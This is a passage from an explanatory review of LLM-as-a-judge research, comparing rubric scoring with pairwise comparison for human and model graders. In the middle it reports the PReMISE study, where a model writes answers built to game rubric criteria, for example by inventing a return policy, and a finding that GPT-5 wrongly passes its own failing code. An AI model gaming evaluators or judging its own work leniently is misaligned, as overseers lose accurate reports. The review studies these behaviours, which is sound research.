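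The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the intended answer in only 55.7% of their comparisons. They are a small group, but their choices raise some doubt about whether the intended order matches what senior lawyers value.

### Marking and comparing exam answers

Research on school exams avoids the problem of artificial quality levels by using real pupils' work and checking the results against their other grades. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 essays from an English exam that pupils in England take at about age 16. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay out of 40 with a mark scheme, a kind of rubric. Another 16 examiners had compared random pairs of essays, judging each essay about 13 times in total. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the pupils' results in English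 coursework and English literature.

| Method | Coursework | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner's mark | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Average of two marks | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Real comparisons | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of 17 marks | 0.660 | 0.740 |

For every real comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given both essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. These artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the real comparisons did, even though the examiners who made the real ones had more experience with this exam.

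Seeing two essays together therefore doesn't seem to have improved the examiners' judgment. Comparison beat a single mark because it combined many opinions and cancelled out each examiner's severity, as Thurstone's model would predict. Each comparison was quick, but the full set took about as long as marking every essay three times and predicted pupils' other results only about as well as marking every essay twice. Each correlation included fewer than 130 pupils, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

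In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a study for England's exam regulator, Holmes, Black and Morin gave examiners explicit criteria for comparing 60 answers to each of three history questions. Senior examiners drew a diagram of what a good answer to each question does, such as weighing the evidence in a source. They then spent a day training the other examiners to apply it, with sample answers at several levels of quality.

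The rankings from these comparisons correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with rankings from ordinary marking, which used a separate mark scheme. The two methods predicted the pupils' marks on another history paper equally well, with an average correlation of about 0.56. The two written standards may have led to nearly the same order because the examiners shared an idea of good history that mattered more than the details of either document, or because they kept thinking in terms of mark schemes they already knew. No group compared the answers without criteria, so the study can't show what the diagrams added.

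### Adding a rubric to human comparisons

Li and colleagues ran the closest human test of that question while preparing the web application benchmark. Two members of the team compared pairs of working web pages, first without a rubric and later with a handwritten rubric tree for each request. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which their verdicts matched.

| | No rubric (100 pairs) | Rubric (50 pairs) |
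|---|---|---|
| Ties allowed | 65.0 | 92.0 |
| Ties left out | 91.3 | 95.5 |

The gain of 27 points is too large to be chance, even with such small samples, but it falls to 4.2 points, with a margin of error of about 9, when ties are left out. If the second row leaves out every pair that either person called a tie, then without a rubric the two people picked opposite winners in at most 6 of their 35 disagreements. In the rest, one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

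The rubric may not account for all of the larger gain. Annotators were also told to name a winner whenever they saw an important difference, and that instruction alone could have settled many disagreements about ties.

This result may be compatible with the experiments on LLM judges. On pairs with a clear winner, the same kind of rubric raised the judges' agreement with the labels by an average of 0.4 points over a generic scale, and it might help human graders just as little on such pairs.

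### Why agreement is not correctness

Two graders can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. If two people each pick the better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If both instead follow exactly the same rule, and that rule picks the better answer 70% of the time, they agree on every pair but their accuracy falls to 70%.

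Agreement does put a ceiling on accuracy. If there are no ties, exactly one grader is right in every disagreement, so two graders who agree on a share $A$ of pairs have an average accuracy of at most

$$\frac{1 + A}{2}.$$

Graders who agree on 60% of pairs can't be right more than 80% of the time on average. But even graders who always agree could be wrong about every pair. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) states the general principle that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

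In the web page annotations, with ties left out and no rubric, the two annotators agreed with each other on 91.3% of pairs but matched the votes of the users who had requested the pages on only 77.4%. Li and colleagues regard those votes as noisy, and some users probably voted carelessly. But the annotators were two software specialists on the same team, and may have shared tastes that ordinary users lacked. We can't determine from these agreement figures which group judged the pages more accurately.

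A shared rubric makes this harder to resolve because it helps define the right answer. Li and colleagues told their annotators to treat the rubric tree as the definitive guide for difficult decisions. Annotators who follow that instruction will agree with each other more often, and a judge given the same tree will agree with them more often, whether or not the tree reflects what users want. Similarly, *SoK* describes a German mock law exam in which the spread between graders was 2.94 points with a marking scheme and 5.25 without one. The scheme probably made grades depend less on the grader, but the narrower spread doesn't show that the grades were closer to what the students deserved.

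Graders can also disagree often and still be right as a group. In *JudgmentBench*, two lawyers who compared the same two levels favoured the same one only 55.3% of the time, partly because they usually saw different versions of the answers. Two people who are each right 66.9% of the time and make independent errors would agree almost exactly that often. The lawyers' pooled verdicts still put the levels in the intended order.

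### What carries over to models

*JudgmentBench* gave the same tasks to eight LLM judges, and all eight put more pairs in the intended order when they compared answers than when they scored them with the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 89.0% of pairs as intended by comparison and 46.5% with rubrics, while GPT-5.4 ordered 59.9% and 42.7%. Rubrics that fail to separate answers are evidently a problem for both people and models. However, the high comparison scores don't prove good judgment, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored about 99%. The study reversed the lengths only for the lawyers.

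People and models used the rubrics differently. GPT-5.4 awarded more points to better answers for meeting criteria, but it also deducted more from them for faults, which cancelled the gain. Without deductions, its average scores put the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the lawyers, the share rose only from 57% to 63%. A rubric that people have tested may therefore need different scoring rules when a model applies it.

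Human examiners and LLM judges also differ in how much they benefit from seeing two answers together. Examiners gained nothing measurable from it in Benton and Gallacher's study, whereas the LLM judges that graded answers in 47 language varieties gained 16.7 points. Part of the difference may come from the scales, since a mark out of 40 produces fewer ties than a grade out of five.

Pooling may also work less well for models than for people. If GPT-5.4's errors had been independent, its 59.9% accuracy on single comparisons would have put about 80% of the pairs of levels in the right order after pooling. Its pooled judgments ordered only 71% correctly, while the lawyers' came within 2 points of the equivalent prediction. Some tasks may have been harder for GPT-5.4 than others, but the shortfall is what we would expect if a model repeats the same mistake each time it judges a task. In that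 case, pooling 17 judgments from one model would help much less than pooling judgments from 17 people.

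## Is preference prediction an internalised capability?

Li and colleagues suggest that guidance had little effect in their tests because predicting preferences by comparison is already "an internalized capability in models". Elsewhere they extend this idea to evaluation in general, and conclude that guidance brings only marginal benefits when a judge compares two answers. They also noticed that judges trained to reason did relatively well without criteria, and suggest that rigid metrics may constrain a judge's reasoning.

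The hypothesis has to mean that a judge already has whatever a prompt could teach it, which could be true even of a bad judge if its mistakes came from something other than ignorance of the criteria. It can't mean that these judges predict preferences well, because even the best of them matched far fewer labels than human experts did. Li and colleagues conclude that judges have trouble translating abstract qualities into scores and rubrics.

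### The studies cited for the hypothesis

Besides the LLMBar experiment, in which general rules actually raised GPT-4's accuracy by 6.5 points, the two passages cite three studies.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording a question changes how well a model answers it. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 paraphrased templates for each benchmark, and graded the answers in two ways. The older method matches text patterns or compares the probabilities of the answer options. In the newer method, an LLM judge sees the correct answer and decides whether the model's answer means the same.

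On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the older grading, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with half a point under the LLM judge. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

So capable models usually understand a question however it is worded, but this does not show that rubrics are redundant. The templates only reworded instructions, whereas a rubric can add a fact or a priority. The paraphrases also went to the models answering the questions, not to the judge. The judge always had the correct answer, which is a strong form of guidance.

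Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a judge from Qwen 2.5 32B in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They first trained the model to imitate GPT-4o judgments that had picked the right winner whichever answer came first. The model then wrote several judgments on pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong or judged inconsistently, and they used direct preference optimisation to train it to favour the judgments that reached the right verdict. The table compares the judge with the ordinary chat version of Qwen 2.5 32B on RewardBench.

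| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 96.6 | 76.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Trained judge | 96.6 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 92.7 |

Training on labelled pairs added 7.2 points on hard chat pairs and 11.3 on reasoning tasks, which suggests that the ordinary model had not fully internalised these preferences. It added nothing on easy chat pairs, where the ordinary model was already nearly perfect. Imitating GPT-4o's judgments alone brought the average only to 87.7%, so most of the gain came from the second stage. Yu and colleagues use "general ability" to mean that the trained judge also did about as well as the ordinary model on tests of knowledge, mathematics and chat, not that the ordinary model had already internalised the preferences.

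The third study is about sorting texts into ordered classes, such as negative, neutral and positive. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LAMPO*, compare each new text with one labelled example at a time and ask, for instance, which of the two is more hateful. The text receives the example's label as a number, plus 1 if it wins and minus 1 if it loses. Suppose there are five examples of each class, labelled 0, 1 and 2. A neutral text should beat the negative examples, tie with the neutral ones and lose to the positive ones, for a total of

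$$5(0+1) + 5(1) + 5(2-1) = 15.$$

A negative text should score 5 and a positive one 25, so cutoffs near 10 and 20 separate the classes.

With Google's PaLM 2 and five examples per class, this method scored 68.9 on detecting hate speech, compared with 48.8 when the model was given all the examples in one prompt and asked for the class. On film reviews, the gain was only 0.6 points. The result supports the anchoring argument, since each example gives the model a fixed point for comparison. But labelled examples are a form of guidance, and every comparison used one, so Qin and colleagues did not test whether a judge can do without guidance.

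### Applying criteria, choosing them and weighing them

"Internalised" could refer to three abilities: applying a given criterion, knowing which criteria matter for a particular request, and weighting those criteria as the labellers do. The evidence for each differs a good deal.

Strong models can apply a criterion when it is clear. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check. On formatting instructions, the judges marked between 81% and 91% of the criteria correctly. Their accuracy in judging whether code passes particular tests ranged from 46% for Gemma 3 4B to 97% for GPT-5. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had.

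Web pages are harder to judge. Li and colleagues collected 502 cases in which a judge reads a page's code and decides whether a given feature works. GPT-4.1 was right 75.1% of the time. It found 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it reported as working did not work. Judges could also be too literal. One requirement was a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the judge failed a page whose row was labelled "Presentation", although people accepted it as equivalent.

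A rubric can't much help a judge that gets a quarter of such checks wrong. Part of the problem is that the annotators used the running pages, while the judges had only the code and a screenshot. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70.3% to 60.6% without the code but only to 69.6% without the screenshot, so it was judging mostly from source code, which users don't see.

People who want a high score can exploit mistakes in applying criteria. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An answer might sound helpful and factual but invent a 60-day return policy, for example. A second model judged the answers, and a third checked whether each high-scoring answer was a cheat. Between 30% and 52% of the attempts succeeded, depending on where the rubric came from. These rates are approximate,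 because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the cheats that the third model identified in a sample.

The hypothesis does worst on whether judges know which criteria matter. On RubricBench, model-written rubrics recovered at most 54% of the human criteria, and replacing a judge's own rubric with a human one raised agreement by 26 points. If the judges had known, for example, that asking for a missing interest rate mattered more than producing a figure, the human rubric could not have helped so much. But RubricBench's pairs are unusually difficult. On ordinary chat pairs, judges without any rubric are often right more than 95% of the time, so they must be using suitable criteria there, whether or not they could write them down.

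**Weighing criteria.** Here too, judges do not fully share the labellers' priorities. In the experiments with learned criteria, agreement fell by 18.5 points when every criterion counted equally. In CriterAlign, adding a short account of what past voters had cared about improved on an ordinary prompt by 4 points. Judges' priorities also differ from one model to another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that five open judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after correcting for how each used the scale. If training had given every model the same human preferences, the family should matter less.

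### How much of a preference can a rubric state?

A judge may also have learned things that no rubric contains. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They gathered 317 million real decisions about 2.8 million texts in seven fields, such as whether to grant a patent, accept a conference paper or upvote a joke.

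For each of 42 tasks, they trained three kinds of predictor:

- One uses only the results of computer programs, such as how many software tests a code change fixes.
- Another also uses an LLM's scores on written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives.
- A full model learns from the texts and the outcomes directly.

The difference between what the full model and the one with written criteria can predict is the articulability gap, the part of a preference that a model can learn but the criteria don't express. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, written criteria captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict. In some other fields they captured as little as 61%, and the gaps were largest in peer review and creative writing. The gap was also wider for community votes than for choices by expert editors or prize juries, which matters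 for LLM judges because several benchmarks take their labels from the votes of ordinary chatbot users.

Such a gap might only mean that nobody had thought of the right criterion yet. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for criteria in rounds and estimated the value of those they had not found:

$$\text{undiscovered value} \le G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + s\,v_{\text{cap}}.$$

$G$ is the improvement from the latest round, and $\mu$ is the chance that the next proposed criterion is new. Suppose the latest round added 1 point and a fifth of its proposals were new. All further rounds together should then add at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 points, if the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The last term allows for $s$ exceptions, which are rare but important criteria that may turn up late, each adding at most $v_{\text{cap}}$.

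These results support a limited form of the internalisation hypothesis. A model trained on preferences can learn something that a rubric can't supply, and it may lose some of that knowledge when made to concentrate on the rubric. Spangher and colleagues found this loss when they put more emphasis on the written criteria in a preference model. Such a loss would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B did so much worse on ordinary chat pairs when its prompt restricted it to a rubric it had written.

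But the full models had learned each task from that task's own labels. An ordinary LLM judge hasn't been trained this way on, say, a particular jury's preferences. The study compares its predictors to three methods of post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Those methods reward a model for passing program checks, satisfying written principles or pleasing people. The experiment shows what a model can learn from preference labels, but not how much of that it retains after post-training. Spangher and colleagues also don't claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words.

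### Do judges tell their criteria apart?

If a judge relies on one overall impression, changing the criterion should barely change its scores. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, 2026) found evidence of this while preparing training data for the open Apertus models. Qwen 3 235B scored 6.2 million answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each quality had its own rubric and was scored in a separate call, so the judge could not copy one score to the next. The correlations between the four scores still ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. If every pair had a correlation of 0.88, a single axis would account for (1 + 3 × 0.88)/4 = 91% of the scores' variation.

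This overstates how little the judge distinguishes between the four qualities. The answers came from models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and a very weak model's answer is likely to be unhelpful, untruthful and off the point. Hard prompts also lower all four scores together. The team removed both effects in a separate dataset of about 60,000 prompts. From each score, they subtracted the prompt's average and the model's average for the same quality, then added back the overall average. Suppose an answer scores 4 for honesty, where answers to that prompt average 3, the model averages 3.5 and all answers average 3. Its adjusted score is 4 − 3 − 3.5 + 3 = 0.5, which means it scored half a point higher than expected for that prompt and model. The adjustment lowered the correlations in this dataset from 0.75–0.85 to 0.64–0.75. By the same calculation as before, one axis would still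 account for about 77% of the variation.

Overlap between the rubrics accounts for some of what remains, since the ones for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness all mention correct facts. The judge also had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning, which probably makes it more likely to rely on its first impression. The next table shows how often its scores ranked the better answer first under each rubric. The last column covers RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test whether a judge puts substance ahead of style.

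| Rubric | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 67.9 |
| Honesty | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 74.6 |
| Instruction following | 75.7 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 71.5 |
| Truthfulness | 76.0 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 80.4 |

The judge evidently did follow the rubrics, but the effects cancelled out in the average, leaving the overall scores nearly the same. On the hard pairs, the judge scored 12.5 points higher with the truthfulness rubric than with the helpfulness rubric, which gives its top grades to extensive, in-depth answers. On the easy pairs, it did better with the helpfulness rubric, scoring 88.5% compared with 82.2% for truthfulness.

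Roy and colleagues found that different rubrics led to similar overall scores in pairwise comparison. They gave three judges reusable rubrics from six methods, five of which derive their criteria from human preferences. One method's criteria applied to 3% of requests on average and another's to 82%, yet agreement with human preferences was 68.7% with the first and 68.2% with the second. With the smallest judge, Qwen 3 32B, even the team's own improved rubric did worse than no rubric.

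One rubric stood out, with 65.0% agreement. Its criteria described ways answers often differ, such as length, regardless of which answer people preferred. When Roy and colleagues replaced them with criteria that usually favoured the preferred answer, agreement rose to 68.6%. Both versions had 20 criteria, so the number of criteria can't explain the gain. The team measured each figure on thousands of pairs it had not used to find the criteria.

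The gain depended on the prompt. The better criteria added 2.7 points when the judge read the rubric and went straight to a verdict, and 4.6 when it first scored the answers on each criterion. Scoring first made the judge rely more on the rubric, so the poor rubric hurt more and the good one helped slightly more.

### Evidence from inside the models

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a finding that any model trained by ordinary next-token prediction already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. This is plausible because a model that has learned how good answers usually continue will assign them higher probabilities, which can serve as a score. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained a classifier on the internal representations of general models such as Llama and Mistral. The classifier performed well, which suggests that those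 representations carry information about response quality.

These studies give the most direct support for the word "internalised", but they concern what a model contains. A classifier trained on labels can pick out information that the model never uses when asked for a verdict. The studies also don't show that these signals cover a particular user's unstated priorities.

A model may also have internalised a shortcut. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested leading reward models on reasoning problems and found that they rely heavily on complete chains of steps and familiar patterns. Their scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. Such a judge could do well on ordinary pairs, where sound solutions usually look sound, but fail when the more polished answer is wrong.

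Skill at answering also doesn't guarantee skill at judging. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites two earlier studies, one that reported a strong correlation between the two abilities and one that found they don't necessarily go together. Both studies compared only overall results on whole datasets. In the experiments with financial questions, judges did much better on questions they could answer themselves but still made some errors on those, which suggests a reason for the disagreement.

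### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations could account for the small gains from rubrics. The table sets what each one predicts against the findings.

| Explanation | Prediction | Findings that fit | Findings that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge already predicts preferences | Neither guidance nor further training helps much | Generic rubrics add 0 to 2 points on ordinary pairs | Human rubrics add 26 points on difficult pairs; training adds 5.7 on RewardBench |
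| The other answer supplies the anchor | Guidance helps single-answer scoring much more than comparison | The rubric tree adds 9.7 points to single-answer grading and 0.4 to comparison | References help both about equally; general rules add 6.5 points to comparison on LLMBar |
| The guidance repeats what the judge knows | Only guidance with a new fact or priority helps | Human and learned criteria far outperform the judge's own on RubricBench | Some self-written rubrics lower agreement, which mere repetition should not do |
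| The judge doesn't follow the guidance | Good, bad and reversed rubrics lead to similar verdicts | Reversing medical criteria flips only 17% to 32% of verdicts | Good rubrics raise agreement and bad ones lower it, sometimes by more than 10 points |
| Noisy labels hide the gain | Measured gains are a fixed fraction of true gains | Annotators and users often disagree about web pages | Shrinking a gain from 10 points to 1 would take labels that are barely better than chance |

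Results from single-answer grading also support the anchoring explanation. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. This can happen if a judge wrongly accepts fewer answers but wrongly rejects more. In a pairwise comparison, a stricter standard applies to both answers, so the verdict stays the same.

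Random variation in the judge's verdicts could also hide part of a gain, but only a small part. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when judges ran again at a setting that allows variation. Even if a judge departed from its usual verdict that often, a 10-point gain would still appear as 7.3 points (10 × (1 − 2 × 0.136)).

It is harder to tell a judge that ignores a rubric from one that doesn't need it. The gain from a rubric follows the same formula as the gain from a reference, $\lambda(s-a)$, where $\lambda$ is now the share of pairs on which the judge follows the rubric, $s$ is how often the rubric leads to the right verdict, and $a$ is how often the judge's own opinion does. The gain is small if the judge rarely follows the rubric or if the rubric is hardly more accurate than the judge's own opinion.

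RubricBench gives a rough estimate of $\lambda$ for a good rubric. People using the human rubrics were right 92% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.3% without a rubric and 82.5% with one. If the human score measures how accurate the rubrics are, $\lambda$ is about 25.2/34.7, or 73%. At that rate, a 1-point gain from a generic rubric would mean that the rubric is only 1.4 points more accurate than the judge. If $\lambda$ were 20%, closer to the results with reversed medical criteria, the same gain would mean a 5-point advantage, most of which the judge fails to use.

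The reversed criteria may understate how often judges follow a sensible rubric. A judge has good reason to resist a criterion that seems to reward bad medical advice, just as judges resisted reference answers that contradicted well-known facts. Human criteria on RubricBench rarely have this problem.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would give the same judge four versions of the prompt: one with no rubric, one with the correct rubric, one with a rubric for an unrelated request and one with the correct rubric reversed. The three rubrics should be equally long and the judge should work through each in the same way. Any change caused by the unrelated rubric would then come from the extra text or reasoning, and the difference between the correct and reversed rubrics would show how far the judge follows the content. If a reversed rubric leads to the right verdict with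 probability $1-s$, that difference is

$$\lambda s - \lambda(1-s) = \lambda(2s-1),$$

which doesn't depend on how good the judge's own opinion is.

Each reversed rubric must express a preference that a reasonable person could hold. For the savings question, the correct rubric rewards asking for the interest rate, and the reversed one would reward assuming a typical rate and giving a figure. A judge has no strong reason to reject either rubric.

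The experiment should also use the same model before and after training on human preferences. In the following invented example, the correct rubric leads to the right verdict 85% of the time. Before training, the judge is right 65% of the time without the rubric and follows the rubric on 60% of pairs. The other two rows show two ways training could make the rubric less useful.

| Judge | No rubric | Correct rubric | Reversed rubric |
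|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 65% | 77% | 35% |
| After training, if it has learned the preferences | 80% | 83% | 41% |
| After training, if it has stopped following rubrics | 65% | 68% | 57.5% |

In both cases the gain from the correct rubric falls from 12 points to 3. An experiment with only the first two prompts could show that the trained judge was better in one case, but not whether it still followed the rubric. The reversed rubric shows this because it leaves a difference of 42 points for the judge that has learned the preferences and 10.5 points for the judge that has stopped following rubrics.

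Two studies cover parts of this experiment. The test on HealthBench reversed the criteria, but for single answers rather than pairs. Roy and colleagues compared equal numbers of better and worse criteria on the same pairs, and found that judges respond to a rubric's content in pairwise comparison. Neither study compared a model before and after preference training.

The closest test comes from Yu and colleagues, who gave their trained judge three prompts: RewardBench's standard English prompt, a brief Chinese one with no added information, and a longer Chinese one with context and evaluation criteria. The judge's scores varied little, as the internalisation hypothesis predicts. But its training had included many rewritten prompts with different criteria, so it may have learned to give the same verdict whatever the prompt asked for. It also scored best on the prompt with the criteria. Yu and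 colleagues didn't run the same three prompts on the untrained model or try a reversed rubric, so their results don't show whether the judge knew the preferences or just ignored the instructions.

For the full experiment, 500 pairs would be enough, whereas detecting a 1-point gain from a rubric can take more than 9,000. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the correct and reversed rubrics would be under 9 points even if every verdict changed, which is small enough to tell 42 points from 10.5.
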